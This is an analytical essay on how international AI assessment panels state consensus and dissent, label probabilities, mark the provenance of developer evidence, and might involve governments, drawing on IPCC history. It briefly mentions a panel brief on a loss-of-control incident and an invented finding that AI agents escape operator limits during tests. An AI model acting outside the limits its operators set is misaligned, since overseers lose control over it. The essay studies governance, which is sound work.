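A single decision-maker can end an argument in an afternoon, a large advantage in a field that moves this fast, but the text then depends on one person's judgement of whose evidence is better. If forty members decide together, they are less likely to all overlook the same thing, though without a rule for ending arguments the most persistent members may win them.

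### Ways of stating a collective judgement

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), a member of the safety report's writing group, distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus. He thinks the safety report does the first well, and that it can report existing agreement among researchers but shouldn't try to create it. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to form the consensus instead. The distinction shows that "consensus" can mean either agreement that a panel finds in the field or agreement that its members reach among themselves. The UN Panel's "broad consensus" is the second kind, but a minister could easily mistake it for the first.

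One way for a panel to state a joint view is unanimity, which requires every member to accept every sentence. Readers can then put a lot of weight on the text, because even the most sceptical member accepted it. But unanimity gives each member a veto. If each of 40 members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to any given sentence, only about 13% of the sentences would pass without an objection. In practice members would reword the rest until nobody objected, and the easiest way to do that is to make the sentences vague.

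Under broad consensus, a sentence stays in the report if most members accept it and the others are willing to tolerate it. This is faster and allows sharper wording, but readers can't tell whether two members had doubts or fifteen did.

A noted dissent records the minority's view in a footnote to the disputed sentence. The footnote should give the number of members on each side, because a dissent from one member can otherwise make a 39-to-1 split look even. A separate opinion lets a member explain her reasoning at length, as judges at the International Court of Justice do. This suits a dispute about method that affects a whole chapter, but it would be a poor way to handle forty small disagreements. A journalist might also report the separate opinion and ignore everything else.

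Bommasani explains that IPCC authors look for agreement through discussion rather than by voting. When they can't reach it, they can describe the competing interpretations or use terms with fixed meanings to express how uncertain they are.

### Words with numbers attached

The IPCC has two sets of these terms. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree about it. Likelihood is a probability:

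| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Keeping likelihood and confidence separate is useful because a panel can have little confidence in a low estimate. For example, it might think that an AI-assisted pandemic in the next five years is very unlikely, but have low confidence in that judgement because hardly anyone has studied the question. A government might reasonably respond by paying for research, which it wouldn't do if the same estimate were based on decades of data.

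Readers don't take the terms to mean what the scale says. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers differed from the official ranges even when people had the scale in front of them. A follow-up by Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that people everywhere read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers came closer to the official ranges when each sentence gave the numbers next to the term.

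If an AI panel used probability words without numbers, readers would therefore underrate the harms it considered most likely and overrate the remote ones. Printing the range every time, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", is ugly, but the experiments suggest that it helps.

The UN Panel's July report has no such scale. In its summary, the Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%, and a minister would treat those very differently. The word probably appeals to panels partly because members who disagree about the probability can all sign a sentence that uses it.

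### Thirty experts at 5%, ten at 40%

Terms with fixed meanings don't help much if the panel has already combined its members' differing estimates into a single number. Suppose 40 experts estimate the chance that an AI agent will cause a major blackout within five years. Thirty say 5% and ten say 40%. The median is 5%, because more than half the experts gave that estimate. The mean is (30 × 5% + 10 × 40%) ÷ 40 = 13.75%, which none of them gave. Neither number shows that the experts are split.

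The median is especially poor at reflecting a minority's view. If the ten raised their estimate of the blackout's probability from 40% to 90%, the median would still be 5%, even though they make up a quarter of the panel. The mean would rise to 26.25%, but it would be the same if all 40 experts had given that estimate.

On the IPCC's scale, 5% is "very unlikely", 13.75% is "unlikely" and 40% is "about as likely as not". The panel could defend any of these phrases from the same answers, so whoever drafts the sentence has a lot of influence.

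The choice could also change a decision. Suppose the blackout would cost $10 billion and a safeguard that reliably prevents it would cost $2 billion. For a government that goes by expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of a blackout is above 20%. The panel's median and mean are both below that, but a quarter of its members gave estimates well above it. The minister may still side with the thirty, but she should know that the answer depends on which group is right.

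The panel should report the split: "Thirty of 40 members put the probability near 5% and ten put it near 40%." It should also explain why members disagree, which is usually more useful than the numbers. If the ten are the only members who have worked on power grids, a reader might give their view extra weight. If they instead expect companies to give AI agents more control over the grid, the dispute is about adoption, and the panel can name the data that would settle it.

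The July report comes close to this when it gives a survey's median forecast of how much AI will add to American productivity. It explains in a note that experts who assume the same pace of AI progress still disagree widely about its economic effect. An economist can see from that note what to study next. The report includes nothing comparable on disagreements among the panel's own members.

### What the UN Panel's disclaimer covers

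The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes a disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues slightly misquote this as a statement that no member endorses every point, whereas the actual wording allows for members who agree with all of it. Their main criticism doesn't depend on the quotation. The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", and Tucker and colleagues think it has played down the disagreements. They want it to publish the threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority views and set out competing positions where members don't agree.

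Parts of the report support them. The main takeaway of the chapter on AI science is that the field is advancing from today's reasoning models towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". Researchers disagree a great deal about whether and when that will happen. Forty people from such different fields probably don't all expect it, yet the takeaway includes no probability or dissent.

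Elsewhere the panel is more open than the criticism suggests. It cites an American study that found employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. It gives economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It also lists areas where it can't draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps people outside government to make biological weapons. The panel thus discloses conflicting studies and missing evidence, and withholds only which members hold each view and how many do.

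This formula has several advantages. Forty people, most of whom had never worked together, had three months to write a report on seven domains, and recording every split would have taken meeting time they needed for the evidence. The formula also protects members under pressure at home or at work. And a member who knows she isn't personally vouching for every line can concentrate on the parts she understands. A specialist in machine translation has little to add on critical minerals, so readers would learn nothing from her signature under that paragraph.

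All of this justifies leaving out members' names, but not how many of them agreed with each finding. The panel could hold an anonymous vote on its 20 or so most important findings and print the result beside each one, for example "agree 31, disagree 4, no view 5". Without the "no view" option, members who know nothing about a subject would inflate the majority. The vote would take perhaps an hour of each member's time and would show the panel, ideally before publication, where its consensus was weaker than the co-chairs had thought.

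### Evidence that companies make about themselves

Some of the sharpest disagreements are about whose evidence to believe. A panel that refused all evidence from developers would have little to say about the newest systems. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that companies largely design the tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel bases its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

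They are right about the missing explanation, but they group together sources that deserve quite different amounts of trust. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. That comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models and doesn't sell any, though it needs developers' cooperation to get early access to some of them. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, come from another non-profit, Epoch AI, but OpenAI paid for the creation of much of the test. Scores on the test Humanity's Last Exam come from Scale AI, a company that sells data and services to developers. All three sources are somewhat independent of the developer whose model is being assessed, but to different degrees.

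The panel's account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do to computer systems is much less independent of the developer. According to the report, AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software. Neither claim has its own reference, but the paragraph above them cites a source listed as "Anthropic. (2026, April 7). Project Glasswing: Securing critical software for the AI era." An expert will see at once that the developer is describing its own product, but a diplomat reading the box has to look up the reference at the back and know what Anthropic makes.

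A good provenance mark would answer four questions where the claim appears. Who produced the evidence? What do they gain if people believe it? Who else could repeat the work? What has an outsider confirmed? For the Glasswing page, the mark might read:

> Anthropic reports on its own model and benefits commercially if readers find it impressive. Only organisations that Anthropic selects can use the model. The software's maintainers can confirm that the flaws were real, but not how often the model failed or how much human help it had.

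The mark also has to appear when the summary repeats the claim. In a note in the economics chapter, the panel writes that "OpenAI reports" nearly a billion weekly users of ChatGPT, that other companies report hundreds of millions, and that nobody publishes a combined total. In the executive summary, the panel simply states that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The figure is probably right, but most ministers will read only the summary, and they won't learn there that the evidence consists of companies' own counts.

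A finding important enough for the summary shouldn't rest on a developer's word alone. If no other evidence exists, the sentence should begin by naming the source, for example "Anthropic reports that". This applies to alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A company can benefit from announcing that its model is dangerous, even if doing so may seem to be against its interest, because a model that can break into any system is also an impressive product.

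Panel reports should also mark work by members and their employers. The July report relies several times on the International AI Safety Report, which one of the panel's co-chairs led, including for the warning about companies testing themselves. A box on open-source AI mentions models from Google, Meta and Sberbank, all of which employ members, and the source for Sberbank's model is a post by one of the bank's own subsidiaries. These mentions are brief and look harmless, and marking them would let readers check that.

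The safety report at least has stated criteria for choosing sources that haven't been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, these are a source's originality and impact, and how openly it discusses its methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. The criteria are sensible, but a company could meet them all with a well-written paper about a test it designed to pass. A further criterion, whether anyone without a stake in the result has been able to check it, would deal with that.

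### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The best-known failure of an assessment panel is a badly sourced claim in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change. The IPCC stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. It took this claim from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. An older study had predicted that the world's non-polar glaciers would shrink drastically by 2350, so someone may have mixed up the digits.

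One reviewer pointed out that the claim that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 contradicted the next sentence, which said they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by then. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors left it in. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, more than two years after publication, and by then newspapers around the world were using it to cast doubt on the rest of the panel's work. The date had never been in the summary for policymakers, and the broader finding that glaciers were losing mass was sound, but this did little to limit the criticism at the time.

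The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council concluded that the process had been successful overall, but that authors hadn't always considered reviewers' comments carefully enough and had often failed to follow the IPCC's rule on labelling sources that weren't peer-reviewed. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove. The council wanted to strengthen the role of review editors, who check that authors have dealt with comments properly. The IPCC adopted a protocol for handling possible errors in 2011 and tightened its procedures, which it is still revising. An IPCC paper describes a new review of its principles and procedures in 2026.

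Finding more reviewers may not be enough for AI panels. The IPCC had plenty of reviewers, and they asked the right questions, but no one had the authority to make the authors answer them.

The visible errors in the UN Panel's first report are much smaller, but an outside reader would catch them in a weekend. The executive summary says automated laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold. The chapters behind it claim only a tenfold increase in data throughput, which doesn't necessarily speed up discovery by the same amount. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60%, only for the United States, and compared with 1940. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

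None of this overturns a major finding. The jobs figure wouldn't matter much if it were wrong by a few points. The laboratory claim is more serious because the summary overstates the evidence, and because the glacier error also grew as it passed from one document to the next. If these errors got through, readers can't be confident that there aren't larger ones in passages that are harder to check.

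### Reviewing at the speed of the field

A slow process can also leave findings out of date. In the year that the second safety report took to prepare, according to Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under 10 minutes of a person's work to about half an hour. The UN Panel faced the same problem with a test of AI research skills, and told readers to treat the published results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because newer systems had improved since.

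How long a panel can spend on review depends on how fast its subject changes. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and nearly triples in six months. A two-week outside review would therefore have left the UN Panel's report only slightly less current, and would probably have caught the mistakes above. A six-month review would have left the fast-changing parts well out of date, but many of the findings change much more slowly. The passages on children's rights or on how factories adopted electricity could have gone through months of review without harm, while those on cyberattacks could not. A panel could send chapters on slow-changing subjects out for review early and keep the others open until near the end.

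The other solution is to publish more often. The safety report's team issued two "key updates" between its annual editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, published under the same title (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed a month later, in November, and covered safeguards and risk management. The advisory panel gave technical feedback on both. An update on one subject is shorter, so reviewers can read it carefully in less time.

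The thematic briefs of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve the same purpose. The panel's July report mentions possible briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. Briefs get lighter scrutiny, as Oweke describes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. That would be fine for minor questions, but governments most want a brief quickly when something alarming has just happened. The brief on the Hugging Face incident was about the loss of human control over AI, one of the most disputed subjects the panel covers, so it got the lightest review even though members were especially likely to disagree about it.

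Some of this is unavoidable, since a brief on an incident is of little use a year later. The panel can still limit the damage by stating on the first page who outside the panel read the draft, how long they had, and which review steps the panel skipped. Each brief should also give a date by which the panel will confirm, change or withdraw its findings. For the September brief, the natural date is that of the next annual report, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans for May 2027. Eight months is a long time to leave a serious error uncorrected, so the panel also needs a public page where anyone can report a mistake, and a member who has to reply within, say, two weeks. If a correction changes a finding, the panel should send it to every government that received the original, because officials who have already quoted a brief are unlikely to check it again.

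## How governments approve a summary line by line

The UN Panel publishes a report once its members agree on it. After IPCC authors agree on their summary for policymakers, they must take it to a plenary, where officials from up to 195 governments go through it sentence by sentence while the authors answer questions. The summary becomes final only when no government in the room still objects.

### From the outline to the plenary

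By then, governments have had several chances to influence the report. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, as amended that October, experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report, and they agree its scope, schedule and budget and nominate authors. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments and experts review the second for at least eight. Each government sends a single set of comments, so its ministries have to settle their differences first. Governments then send a final round of written comments on the summary alone.

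A government can keep a subject out of a report most quietly at the outline stage, because nobody has written anything about it yet. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes disputes over whether an outline may contain the words "fossil fuel", which some oil-producing countries opposed.

The plenary usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium, and delegates ask for explanations or propose new wording, which appears on a screen as tracked changes. If delegates disagree over a sentence, the chair can send the countries concerned to a "contact group" in another room, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to an informal "huddle" in the corridor. The plenary approves a sentence once nobody else asks to speak.

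Governments have little time for each sentence. The four summaries of 2013 and 2014 averaged about 10,500 words, or about 420 sentences if each has 25 words. Five days of 12 hours would leave under nine minutes per sentence, not counting the figures and tables. In practice, many sentences go through quickly and a few take most of a night.

Only the summary gets this treatment. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, and journalists often confuse them.

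| Text | What governments do | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | Approve it | They have discussed and agreed every line |
| Main text of the synthesis report, which combines the other reports (30–50 pages) | Adopt it | They have endorsed it section by section, about a page at a time |
| Full report, with its chapters and technical summary | Accept it | They consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not agreed its lines |

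Governments approve the summary line by line, while the IPCC describes each full report on its cover as accepted "but not approved in detail". So when an official says that the world's governments signed off on a finding, it matters whether the finding is in the summary or only in the full report.

### What protects the science

The main safeguard is that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. Governments can't add a claim that isn't in the chapters or reverse one that is.

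Accounts of the process often describe the scientists as having the final say. In PBMC's *Policy directed by science*, for example, the plenary accepts a proposed change only after the scientists judge it sound and consistent with the report. The written rules require only that the lead authors "should be consulted" about consistency. The authors' veto is a custom, though a strong one, because overruling them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, as De Pryck and Hulme point out. They cite the philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, who recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

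The consistency rule doesn't prevent deletions, since a summary that omits a finding doesn't contradict it. Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, told the Associated Press that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, but governments can only move them out (Ritter, 2014, *UN climate report balances science and politics*).

After governments accept the chapters, the authors may still change them to match the approved summary. This is sensible if the plenary has found a mistake or agreed on a clearer term. But authors could also use it to bring a chapter into line with a political compromise, which would be alarming, so the IPCC requires them to list the changes in writing for the governments.

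### What approval does to the text

Most of what people believe about approval comes from anecdotes, but *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) provides measurements. It compares the draft that governments received for written comments with the final version for each of the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of reports, completed in 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%.

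They also classified all 886 changes to one of these summaries, the 2014 one on climate impacts. The summary's authors had made 598 of the changes before the plenary, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The plenary made the other 288, which were more often meant to make the text relevant to policy (15% of recorded purposes, against 6% for the earlier changes) and less often to improve scientific rigour (10% against 18%). That is roughly what one would hope for if officials were asking scientists to explain what a finding meant for them.

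Controversial passages often grew more than the rest. One example is the passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before the planet warms by a given amount. *Changing climate change*, a history of the idea, recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions at the plenary in September 2013. Review comments and rumours had led the authors to expect resistance, and they had prepared for it. The history adds that this passage was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. Mach and colleagues found that it had grown from 145 words to 275.

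When governments couldn't agree, however, they cut a lot. In the 2014 summary on mitigation, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233 and lost three figures. Governments also removed a box on the aim of the UN climate convention from the synthesis report's summary, although they had kept a similar box in the impacts summary after long discussions, and it had grown by a third. Mach and colleagues think the outcome depends on both the politics of the subject and how the scientists chairing a session handle it.

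These results have limits. Word counts can't distinguish an explanation from a hedge. Field is one of the study's four authors, and they classified changes to a summary that his own working group wrote. He knew why people had made those changes, which an outsider wouldn't, but he is also fond of the process. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling it "a little jewel". More importantly, comparing drafts can't reveal what IPCC authors left out because they expected governments to object. De Pryck and Hulme report that these authors look for governments' "red lines" in advance and sometimes censor themselves.

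### Berlin, April 2014

The most disputed approval session was over that summary on mitigation. The draft included graphs that divided countries into four income groups. They showed that emissions from rich countries had started to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, were rising fast.

Some developing countries wanted the graphs to have only two groups, developed and developing, as in the UN climate talks. Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and the United States and other industrialised countries wanted to abandon the two-way division so that large emerging economies would have to do more. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, named Saudi Arabia as an objector, citing unnamed sources. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock 2014) explains that rich countries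 disliked the implication that their larger historical emissions obliged them to do more.

An IPCC vice-chair led 20 hours of talks on the graphs, but the governments never agreed on how to group the countries, and they dropped the graphs.

A separate dispute concerned the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter behind it, described what happened in a letter to the working group's co-chairs, which he published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The plenary reached the section at about 10 pm on the last Friday and couldn't agree how to proceed. A contact group then had two hours to produce something acceptable. Several of the delegates in it, perhaps most, were negotiators in the UN climate talks. They removed almost 75% of the text, in some cases because one or two countries disliked an example, and the plenary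 approved the rest at about 3 am. (His figure is higher than the 66% that Mach and colleagues measured because he started from a later draft.)

Stavins blamed the procedure rather than the delegates. He thought that asking negotiators to approve an assessment of their own negotiations gave them an impossible conflict of interest. In his view, the procedure had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He wanted the IPCC to stop asking governments for unanimous approval of text on this subject and to direct the public to the technical summary and the chapters, which governments hadn't touched. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he complained that some commentators had then presented him as an opponent of the IPCC or even a climate sceptic.

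The co-chairs, including the German economist Ottmar Edenhofer, replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had also agreed to the approved text. They had, but if an author's alternative at one in the morning is to lose the whole section, her agreement shows that the remaining text was accurate and is only weak evidence that she thought it was enough.

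Three groups of authors continued the argument in the journal *Science* that July. David Victor and two colleagues complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work and review. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Kartha's institute, SEI, summarizes their argument that shielding the scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy, and that approval distinguishes the IPCC from many technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and start earlier.

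Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx took a position between these two. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. Edenhofer denied that governments had turned the text into a summary *by* policymakers, arguing that it was still firmly based on the science. But in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a press release from his institute, he warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it couldn't find a way to assess climate policies in the summaries that governments approve.

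"Censorship" is too strong a word for what happened to the graphs, since the material was still available in the technical summary. Dubash and his colleagues are right that grouping countries by income was a choice with political consequences, which governments could reasonably question. The obvious solution was to print the data grouped both ways, but deleting the graphs left ministers with neither version. Stavins has the stronger case on international cooperation. If a panel member had negotiated an agreement, a sensible recusal rule would keep her out of the section that evaluates it, and it's hard to see why the rule should be looser for a government with a veto.

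Despite the disagreement, Stavins and Edenhofer later wrote a paper together on the IPCC's assessments (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016).

### Is approval worth it?

Supporters' main argument for approval is that governments can't later disown what they have approved. The record is mixed. When governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

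So approval doesn't bind anyone, but it makes a finding more awkward to disown, because a government has to explain why it let the sentence through. De Pryck and Hulme note that campaigners also use the summaries as evidence in court. But it isn't clear that they need approved text. When Dutch courts ordered their government to cut emissions faster in the Urgenda case, they relied heavily on a range of 25–40% for rich countries' cuts by 2020. That range came from a chapter in the IPCC's 2007 report, and governments had accepted the chapter but not approved it.

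Another argument is that officials learn the subject by arguing about it. This is very plausible, since few civil servants would otherwise spend a week questioning the people who wrote a report. But most of the evidence comes from participants, and a small group of countries dominates the discussions. Officials from countries that rarely speak may learn a lot by listening, or they may follow only the one paragraph that matters to their government.

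Critics of line-by-line approval point first to omissions like those in Berlin. The IPCC answers that the chapters and the technical summary remain intact. That is a good answer for researchers, but ministers are unlikely to open a 2,000-page report to look for what the summary leaves out.

Critics also complain of delay. The approval session takes about a week in a cycle of five to seven years, so abolishing it would save little time. Governments cause much longer delays through their control of the calendar, as in the IPCC's seventh cycle, which began in 2023. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported from the IPCC's 63rd session that many governments wanted the three main reports in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the reports before approving them. Both camps said developing countries needed to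 play a larger part. The governments again failed to agree and settled for a measure that let work continue in 2026. They still hadn't settled the dates when they agreed the budget in December 2026.

The request for more time may be sincere. A small ministry might have two people to read several thousand pages, and rushed officials make bad decisions about wording. But Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, which led the group that wanted to wait until 2029, all depend heavily on fossil fuels, and a report published that year would miss the stocktake. A government can weaken a report's effect without disputing any of its findings by delaying it until after the decision.

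The most serious objection is that consensus gives every unwilling government a veto. Supporters reply that governments face pressure not to use it. Other delegations can isolate the objector, the chair can keep everyone in the room, and the rules allow a dissent to be recorded in a footnote. Governments dislike being named in the summary, so the threat of a footnote sometimes ends an argument. These pressures worked for the carbon budget but failed in Berlin, probably because the text threatened the negotiating positions of several countries at once and the session was running out of time.

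### Forms in between

A panel can involve governments without copying all of the IPCC's procedure. IPBES comes closest to it. Its plenary approves summaries for policymakers and accepts the chapters behind them, and IPBES takes most of its authors from government nominations.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also submits the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook* to governments for approval. In 2025 they couldn't agree on a summary for the seventh edition, with fossil fuels among the disputed subjects, and UNEP published the full report without one. The approval process failed, but the failure was limited because the scientists could still publish their work.

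Governments play a much smaller part in the assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has three panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its depletion, and technology and economics. The countries in the treaty tell the panels what to assess, at least every four years, and can ask for additional reports. The experts write and finalise the text, which governments use in their negotiations but don't approve.

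Governments have still acted on the reports, tightening the treaty's limits several times, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The Montreal Protocol is therefore the best evidence that governments can feel bound by findings they never approved. But it may have succeeded for other reasons. A small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes turned up fairly soon, and questions such as whether a foam can be made without a particular gas are easier to answer than most questions about climate policy. AI also has a small number of leading developers, but their product has no obvious substitute.

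Governments established the newest of these panels, on chemicals, waste and pollution, in June 2025 after three years of talks. In UNEP's *Institutional arrangements and rules of procedure for sessions of the plenary* (2023), the secretariat for those talks proposed a plenary of member states that would meet at least once a year and decide matters of substance by consensus. Observers could attend but not block a decision. A committee with five experts from each region would oversee the science. The secretariat warned that if the plenary met too rarely, finished work would have to wait for its endorsement. It left the plenary to decide how governments would adopt or approve reports, a choice that largely determines whether a panel ends up like the IPCC or like the ozone panels.

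Neither the UN Panel nor the International AI Safety Report needs governments to approve its text. The ozone panels are the closest comparison, but they answer questions from the governments that use their reports, which neither AI body has to do.

### One sentence through both procedures

An invented example shows what each procedure would do to a finding about loss of control. Suppose the authors of an AI report have written a chapter on safety tests, and their draft summary includes this sentence:

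> Current safeguards are unlikely (0–33%) to stop the most capable AI agents from escaping human control during tests.

Under the IPCC's procedure, a delegate asks what "escaping human control" means. The authors offer "acting outside the limits their operators set", which is how they defined it in the chapter. Another delegate asks whether the finding applies to agents without internet access. It doesn't, because all the tests in the chapter gave the agents access. A third, whose country is home to a large developer, wants to replace "are unlikely (0–33%) to" with "may not". The authors refuse because the chapter gives a probability. After forty minutes the sentence reads:

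> In tests with internet access, safeguards in use in 2026 are unlikely (0–33%) to stop the most capable AI agents from acting outside the limits their operators set.

This wording is longer and clumsier than the draft, but more accurate. If the plenary approved it, the developer's home government would find it hard to claim a month later that the risk was science fiction.

Now suppose that the third delegate has instructions not to accept any probability. The contact group meets at midnight, and someone proposes a compromise:

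> The effectiveness of safeguards for AI agents varies.

The authors can't object that this wording contradicts the chapter, because it's true. They can accept it, insist on their own sentence and risk losing it, or threaten to leave. If enough sentences end up like this, the summary can be useless even though every line passes the consistency test.

At the UN Panel, the members would discuss the original sentence among themselves, mostly online. A specialist in safety testing would probably notice the missing condition about internet access. Perhaps nobody would ask for a definition of "escaping human control", since most members would already have one in mind. The sentence would appear within weeks, and would keep its probability if the members had agreed to give one. If six of them thought the probability was too high, readers wouldn't know. The developer's home government could dismiss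 the finding as the opinion of forty individuals, without having to explain why it had earlier approved it.

In the International AI Safety Report, the government's nominee would see the sentence in draft and could object. Under the procedures for the first edition, Bengio could keep the sentence and the nominee could record a dissent in a footnote. Readers would then see both the finding and the objection, which is more useful than a vague compromise or no sign of disagreement. But the footnote would come from one adviser, so her government could still ignore the report.

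### Should governments approve an AI summary?

The two-body plan from Pouget and colleagues and the Oxford council plan would both have given governments a larger role. Bommasani also models his NeurIPS proposal on the IPCC. A conference could establish how far researchers agree, perhaps better than a panel of forty, but it couldn't provide the consent of governments. Yet Bommasani attributes part of the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in selecting experts and setting the scope.

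Applying the IPCC's full procedure to an annual AI report would be a mistake. Its three review periods normally add up to at least 24 weeks, not counting writing and revision. The UN Panel wrote its whole first report in about half that time. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 during 24 weeks of review.

Politics would be a bigger problem than timing. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, but under a consensus rule either could have blocked any sentence the panel wrote. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so their governments would be approving findings about products they regard as strategically important. They would be in much the same position as Stavins's negotiators, but with more money at stake.

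Still, if both of those governments approved a short statement about the loss of control over AI, it would be worth more diplomatically than a long report from experts. The best way to get one is probably to negotiate it separately from the annual report. The panel would publish its own summary each year, as it does now. Every two or three years, governments would negotiate a text of perhaps 40 sentences, drawn only from findings that the panel had already published and that were unlikely to date quickly. At the IPCC's average pace this would take about six hours, but three days would be more realistic because the subject is so contentious.

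With this order, a government could keep a finding out of the joint statement, but the public could still see it. If the talks collapsed, as they did over the *Global Environment Outlook*, the panel's report would still stand. The main danger is that officials and journalists would come to treat the 40 approved sentences as the real findings and doubt everything else. Members might also start to write their annual reports with the negotiation in mind, as IPCC authors learn to avoid what governments won't accept.

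A more modest change would borrow from the ozone panels. Governments could send the UN Panel written questions before each annual report, and the panel would answer them or explain publicly why it couldn't. At the Global Dialogue, governments would respond to the findings and put any objections on record. This would give them some of the involvement that developing countries wanted in 2025, but no power over the text. The panel could start this without a new resolution by using its co-chairs' existing meetings with the Assembly.

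If governments ever approve an AI summary, the panel should publish the draft they were given alongside the text they approved. The IPCC already releases its review drafts once a report is final. With both versions of an AI summary, a reader could see within an hour which findings had been removed and which had been reworded so that nobody could disagree with them.

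## Keeping findings apart from recommendations

At an IPCC plenary, any government can object when a sentence in the summary sounds like policy advice. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report have no such meeting, so their authors have to catch these sentences themselves. Drift, a panel's movement from assessing evidence to advising on policy, is usually unintentional. Often, an author who has spent months reading about a danger writes that action is urgent, and colleagues who agree with her don't notice that the sentence isn't a finding.

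The UN Panel's co-chairs told journalists why it should avoid recommendations when they launched its first report on 1 July 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript. Bengio said that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, as in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it didn't prescribe policy. They are right about the rule, but the panel broke it fairly often.

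### Sorting the sentences

Besides findings and recommendations, a report can contain conditional statements, which describe what would serve a given aim or what would follow from a given choice. Evidence can test these as it can test findings. The table sorts some of the wording from the executive summary, the section on governance (3.7) and the section on gaps and next steps (4) of the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

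| Wording | Where | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evaluation methods themselves are underdeveloped" | Summary | Finding | Good existing methods would disprove it |
| Governance instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness" | 3.7 | Finding | A survey of the instruments could check it |
| "Science cannot yet say with confidence" whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy | 4 | Finding | It describes the state of the research |
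| "Without these investments, AI risks widening inequality" | Summary | Conditional | It predicts what follows from a choice |
| Getting AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance" | Summary | Conditional | It names an aim and a means, though the word "good" makes it hard to deny |
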